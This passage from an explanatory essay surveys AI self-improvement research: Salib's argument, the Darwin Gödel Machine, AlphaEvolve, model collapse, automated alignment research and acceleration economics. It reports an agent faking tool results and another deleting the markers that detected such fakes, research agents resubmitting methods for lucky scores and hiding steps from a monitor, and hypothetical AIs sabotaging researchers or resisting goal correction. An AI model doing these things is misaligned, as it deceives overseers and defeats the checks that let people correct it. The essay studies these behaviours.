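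Christiano thought the condition quite plausible but not certain to hold. He also expected the reliability of the people and training methods involved to set a floor on the error rate. Correlated errors create another floor. If the agents share a fifth of their errors, voting can make errors at most five times rarer. After that, R is close to 1, so log R is close to zero and each further gain in reliability requires giving up an enormous amount of capability. The agents would need a different kind of check, or training that removed the shared errors, before another capability step was safe.

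### Whether an AI would choose to improve itself

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. His reason is that a more capable AI with different goals is a threat to whoever builds it, including another AI. Many arguments about AI risk instead assume that such AIs would improve themselves, since greater capability helps with almost any goal. Salib describes AIs as having reasons and fears, but his argument requires only that they act as if they do.

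He imagines an AI whose developers rewarded it for making paper clips, and which learned to value bending metal. It trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting is more efficient than bending, and learns to value casting instead. It makes more paper clips, but to the first AI it is a failure and a competitor for metal. The same reward produced a different goal, and the first AI couldn't copy its own goal directly because that goal is hidden somewhere in billions of numbers that it can't interpret any better than people can.

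Other methods have their own problems. An AI could make exact copies of itself, but if each copy's goal is to be the one that bends as much metal as possible, the copies are rivals. Faster hardware would be less risky for the AI, but the AI might have to build a chip factory, and people would have a good chance of noticing that.

On this account, what an AI does depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to see the risk in doing so, and to align a more capable system with its own goals. Of the six possible orders, Salib thinks the most likely is that an AI will see the risk first, then become able to improve itself, and solve alignment last. He argues that to improve itself on purpose, an AI has to know that it has goals and that a better system might pursue them in unexpected ways, and that knowing this is almost enough to see the danger. He therefore predicts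 that AIs of roughly human ability would prefer to stay at that level until they had solved alignment, which would give people time to solve it too.

People also understand the danger and keep building more capable AI, partly because they fear that their competitors will. Salib thinks AIs might cooperate better, for example by showing one another their code, but he concedes that this works only if the other AI can understand the code. That is a serious difficulty for opaque models. He also suggests that AIs might hold back human researchers by corrupting the researchers' data or adding bugs to their programs. That might delay more capable AI, but an AI that did this would already be out of control.

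### A system too unreliable to see the risk

Salib argues that an AI is able to see the risk in improving itself, but an unreliable AI won't always see it. If an AI recognises the risk 99% of the time and its lapses are independent, the chance that it holds back on all of 1,000 opportunities to improve itself is about 0.004%. A single lapse may be enough for self-improvement. A major change, such as training a new model, would take long enough for the AI to reconsider. Small changes to its instructions or tools give it less time, and each may look too minor to be a threat.

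An unreliable AI could also see the risk but wrongly conclude that it had dealt with it. Salib's six orders assume that an AI either has solved alignment or knows that it hasn't. An AI that tested its successor only on familiar tasks and found nothing wrong might confidently go ahead, just as people might trust an agent tested only with the coin in its usual place.

Salib considers an AI that can improve itself before it can recognize the risk of doing so. He expects it to improve itself for a while, then stop once it understands the risk, and he rates this scenario as moderately dangerous. But its goals may have drifted by then, and it would have reason to protect the new goals and resist anyone who tried to restore the original ones.

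Improvement may not require an AI that makes such a choice. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected AI to speed up its own development as many specialised systems automated research tasks, without any single agent setting out to transform itself. In the proposals and verifier model, too, a proposer doesn't need to know that it has goals. It has to produce changes, a few of which help, and something else can select those. Salib replies that improvement by chance is less dependable than deliberate research, which is true, but a good verifier makes up for much of the difference.

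In a footnote, Salib says that tools with no awareness of their situation are a serious danger when people use them to improve AI. He leaves them out of his argument because they don't decide whether to improve anything. The people who use them make that decision, and an unreliable tool is useful to them as long as they can tell which of its suggestions work.

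## What happened when AI systems were used to improve AI systems

Since 2025, several research groups have let AI systems propose changes to themselves or other AI systems, and used automatic tests to choose which changes to keep. AI companies have also had their models do a growing share of the companies' research. The results have varied with how well anyone could check the work.

### An agent that edited its own code

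The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for a realistic AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tested whether changes helped instead.

The first agent was a simple coding agent made up of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting files. In each round, the software picked an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent read the records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The new agent then attempted ten tasks, and promising agents went on to longer tests of up to 200 tasks. The archive kept every agent that could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. The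 model stayed fixed throughout, so the agents changed only the code around it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

Scores from the search can also overstate how much an agent improved. On Polyglot, the best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full set, while the original agent scored about 14% on both. About a third of the apparent gain disappeared on the full set. Picking the highest of many noisy scores favours agents that got lucky. The SWE-bench score may also be too high, because it comes from tasks used in selecting the best agent.

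Much of the gain did carry over to conditions that the search had not used:

| Where the agent evolved | Where Zhang and colleagues tested it | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23% | 33% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
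| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20% | 24.5% |

The agents gave themselves better editing tools. They also learned to attempt a task several times and have a model pick the best result, and this redundancy and checking might well make an agent more consistent. But Zhang and colleagues report average scores, which don't show how much reliability rose along with capability.

The experiment also tested whether the improved agents were better at making improvements. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon tapered off. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses the term "recursive gain" for cases where a system helps build a successor that can make a similar further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. The comparison is evidence of such a gain, but it doesn't show that the gains would continue. The fixed model presumably limits how much a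 better harness can help.

In another comparison, each new agent replaced the last, so one bad change made later improvements harder. The archive avoided this problem. Twice in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, an agent scored lower than its parent, but the search still built a better agent from it. The agents couldn't edit the archive or the selection procedure, so they couldn't damage this protection against bad changes.

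### How one version defeated a check on its honesty

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes faked the use of its tools when it had a lot of text to process. In one case, it wrote out a command and an invented result showing that six tests had passed, although it had run nothing. This failure is easy to miss because the text looks like the record of a real test. Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce such failures using their system.

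The researchers' software put special markers in the log whenever an agent really used a tool, so that invented tool use could be detected. If the model copied those markers into its own text, the checker counted this as an invented use. An agent with no invented uses could score up to 2, depending on how consistently it used real tools.

One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications, by removing the code that wrote the markers. With no markers to copy, the model could keep inventing tool results undetected. Another agent made real progress, partly by deleting invented tool results from the output, but scored lower, at 1.67.

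Zhang and colleagues instructed the agents not to change the markers and hid the checker's code from them. Agents cheated in this way more often when they could see the code. A comment in the changed code describes a switch to a more structured log, so the agent may not have been trying to evade the check. The search would have favoured the change either way, because it responded only to the score.

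People could find the trick because the system recorded every change and they could read the code, but they could not have read a similar change inside a trained model.

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues scored the agents only on programming. They ran the agents in isolated environments, monitored the changes and found no harmful behaviour, but they warn that the search could make an agent less safe over many generations if its tests don't measure safety.

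### AlphaEvolve and later systems

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, improves programs other than its own harness. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one operation used in training its Gemini models 23% faster, which reduced total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so Gemini models had slightly sped up the training of their successors.

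This kind of change is easy to verify, because an ordinary program can time the operation and check that its output hasn't changed. If the output is the same, the change is also unlikely to affect how the finished model behaves. A new training method or data source would be much harder to check, because it is supposed to change the model's behaviour.

Newer systems change more of the improvement process. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses agents by how promising their descendants look, and Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure that produces the modifications, which has brought gains on several kinds of task. Such a system might find better ways to improve itself than its designers did,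 but it could also break the procedure it needs to make repairs.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE2, a system that improves the tools and instructions of an automated research agent. To guard against lucky scores, AIDE2 keeps a change only if it scores better on separate benchmarks. The paper also lists many experiments in which AI systems improved AI software or training. Nearly all of the successful ones used a fixed automatic score to decide the result.

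### Training a model on its own output

Without a verifier, a model that learns from its own output can get worse. Shumailov and colleagues reported this in *Nature* in 2024 after training a series of language models, each on text written by the previous one. The later models lost rare features of the original text and eventually produced nonsense. The researchers called this model collapse.

One cause is that rare facts can drop out by chance. Suppose 1% of documents mention a particular fact, and each new model learns only from 100 documents written by the last one. The chance that none of the 100 mentions the fact is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, no later model can recover the fact, because each learns only from its predecessor. Real models learn from far more text, but some things are rare enough to disappear in the same way. Each model also adds its own mistakes, and nothing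 removes them.

This result depends on how the researchers chose the training text, so it supports the sceptic less than it seems to. The decline was much smaller when Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original data in every generation. In the same year, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that errors stayed within a limit if each generation added new text to the old data instead of replacing it. Feng and colleagues found, also that year, that discarding bad outputs could prevent the decline even with an imperfect verifier.

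Developers usually filter the text a model generates and mix it with other data before training the next model on it. Model collapse is therefore a good reason to expect a self-improving system to fail if it has no outside information, but a weak reason to expect failure if it has a working test.

### Automated research on known alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to make other models better behaved. Chen is an Anthropic fellow and Kirchner works for the company. The team chose ten failures that existing tests can measure, such as deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs (sycophancy) and following instructions hidden in a document.

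For each failure, five agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, looked for a way to train the problem out of a small model. Each agent proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Monitoring copies of Opus 4.8 checked the code and the description, and rejected methods that used test data or learned from a stronger model. Each approved method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model and posted the result for all five agents to see. Each search lasted up to 48 hours.

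Each score came from three to five tests. For each test, the program calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one the method had closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

It then took the geometric mean, which is high only for methods that do fairly well on every test. A method that closes 40%, 40% and 5% of the gap on three tests has an ordinary average of 28% but a geometric mean of only 20%. A method that makes no progress on one of the tests scores zero overall. This discourages agents from finding a trick that works on only one test. In a separate experiment, improvements from optimising a single test did not carry over to others.

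The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Nearly all the selected methods improved behaviour in simulated conversations, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The failures became less common but didn't disappear. In two runs on sycophancy, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, which tried roughly 150 methods and kept the best, while the people submitted one idea and could not revise it. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, picking the highest of many noisy scores makes the winner look somewhat better than it is. But trying many ideas cheaply is a real advantage of software,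 and an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

Chen and colleagues found cheating by the agents in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In other cases, agents imitated the format of a test or hid a forbidden step from the monitor. The paper reports none of these methods as a success. However, the 2.4% includes only detected cheating. Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the methods and confirmed the suspected cases, and copies of one model may well overlook the same tricks.

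Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly reduced scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They acknowledge that other abilities may have declined, and they didn't test whether the improvements would last through a lot of further training.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. This time, the researchers also rejected any solution that clearly worsened one of the ten failures or made the model more likely to notice that it was being tested. But Sonnet 5 optimised for the same audit that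 produced the final score, so 65% may overstate how well the model would do on a different audit.

These results are encouraging for people who hope AI can help make its successors safer, but they don't yet apply to failures that nobody has a test for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when work is hard to judge, agents and people may miss the same systematic errors and wrongly conclude that a new model is safe. Chen and colleagues also expect some dangerous failures to appear only after an agent has worked for days. Testing a fix for such a failure would take far longer than 30 minutes, and alignment research might fall behind capabilities research, which gets results more quickly.

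### Open-ended research

Research often starts without a score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues tested how agents perform in this situation by giving them the research questions from two unpublished papers, one about controlling the personalities that a language model adopts and the other about detecting a context change in a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus chips for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

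The agents did all the engineering. They rented and repaired machines, ran hundreds of experiments, and wrote up the results. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for clearer writing. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found a few of the minor results interesting, but one reviewer called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agents had begun with sensible ideas, similar to those of the human researchers, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments and presented the failures as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

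Copies of the agents acted as reviewers. They never accepted a draft in 15 rounds of revision, and they pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text instead of changing the research. An agent can therefore notice an error and still not repair it. The copies might not have been good judges, though, because they may have rejected any paper they were given, and it is impossible to tell from two bad papers.

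Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents often gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. But the agents ignored plain instructions about page limits and how long to explore. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways on one of the questions.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect AI to change the world slowly, helped run the study. The team published the reviews and most of the records so that others could check its judgement. Newer models may do better.

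The same model, Opus 4.8, succeeded in the work on alignment failures and failed here. In the first study, the agents could test an idea in half an hour and get a score showing whether it had worked. In the second, they had to judge for themselves whether a weak result was due to a bad idea or a bad experiment. The studies also differ in other ways, so the verifier may not be the whole explanation. AI systems have improved quickly at research that has a definite answer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success on a test of reproducing published results rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later.

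### What AI companies report about their own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work. Agents still did very little high-level planning.

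Success rates are more direct evidence of reliability. From January to July, agents generally completed a larger share of tasks at several different lengths. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An agent that needs help on most long tasks can still save a researcher a lot of time, but it would be much less useful to a misaligned system trying to keep people out of the process.

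OpenAI used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded, and excluded those with an uncertain outcome. Subtle failures might have been counted as successes or excluded, so the true success rate could be lower. The kinds of task that researchers hand over have also changed during the year, which makes the trend hard to interpret.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to ratings by Anthropic's own models. A model may overrate work that resembles its own, and the figure doesn't measure the quality of the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a larger role for AI in research does not by itself show that improvements are leading to further improvements.

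METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One of the report's main pieces of evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's size and wording, and noted its own earlier finding that people answer such questions inaccurately.

With agents producing more, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The Decoder reports that human review of that code has become the bottleneck. If each engineer still spent the same amount of time on review, each line would get about an eighth of the attention. Anthropic could have models do more of the review, but they would share blind spots with the models that wrote the code.

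None of these figures measures whether the resulting models are safer or more reliable. OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't know how to fully automate AI research while keeping the systems it produces aligned, and that it can't assume safety will keep pace.

### Whether the gains compound

Even if AI helps with research, progress need not speed up indefinitely, because further improvements may get harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when improvements in AI would be enough to accelerate further progress without any growth in staff or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires

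(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

Efficiency here means how little computing power developers need to train a model of a given capability. The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so they set the return at 1. The effect of efficiency on capability is about 6.5, meaning that multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 raises a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index by 6.5 points. The product is therefore greater than 1 only if each extra point makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

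Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, which gives a product of about 0.6. In a simplified picture, each improvement then leads to another about 0.6 times as large, so the total, including the original improvement, is about 2.4 times the original. On this estimate, AI already adds a great deal to progress that people start, but the effect of each improvement eventually fades. Cunningham and colleagues also think the 9% has been rising.

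The conclusion is sensitive to the first term. Estimates of how fast efficiency improves vary widely, and the threshold varies with them if research effort still triples each year:

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Extra research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

At the highest of these estimates, 9% would already be enough. But research effort may have grown faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort had grown tenfold in a year along with efficiency, the threshold would be back at 15%. The 9% is also uncertain because it comes from engineers' reports of how much AI speeds them up. In one survey, technical workers reported a speedup of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's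 staff reported about 4 times.

Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. This fits the view that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, although AI could speed up research considerably without doubling its pace.

A temporary acceleration is also possible. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total to 55% of what it was. Even if the process needed no computing power at all, the total would only halve, and further progress would depend on the other process. Similarly, AlphaEvolve sped up one operation by 23% but saved only 1% of training time, which implies that the operation took up about a twentieth of the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" mainly where verifying results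 takes few resources, as when developers make a model run faster, and less where it takes many, as when they design a new kind of model.

AI might also get much better at writing code and optimising algorithms without improving as much at tasks that are harder to check. This would limit its effect on the wider economy, but not necessarily the danger. It is also easy to check whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked, so a system could get much better at hacking while its judgement on open-ended questions stayed poor.

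The premise that components don't get better is false even if self-sustaining acceleration never begins. The calculation deliberately holds staff and computing power fixed, but companies keep adding both. *From Grind to Grasp* notes that progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work, as long as enough work is added. Running more copies of an agent is one way to add it.
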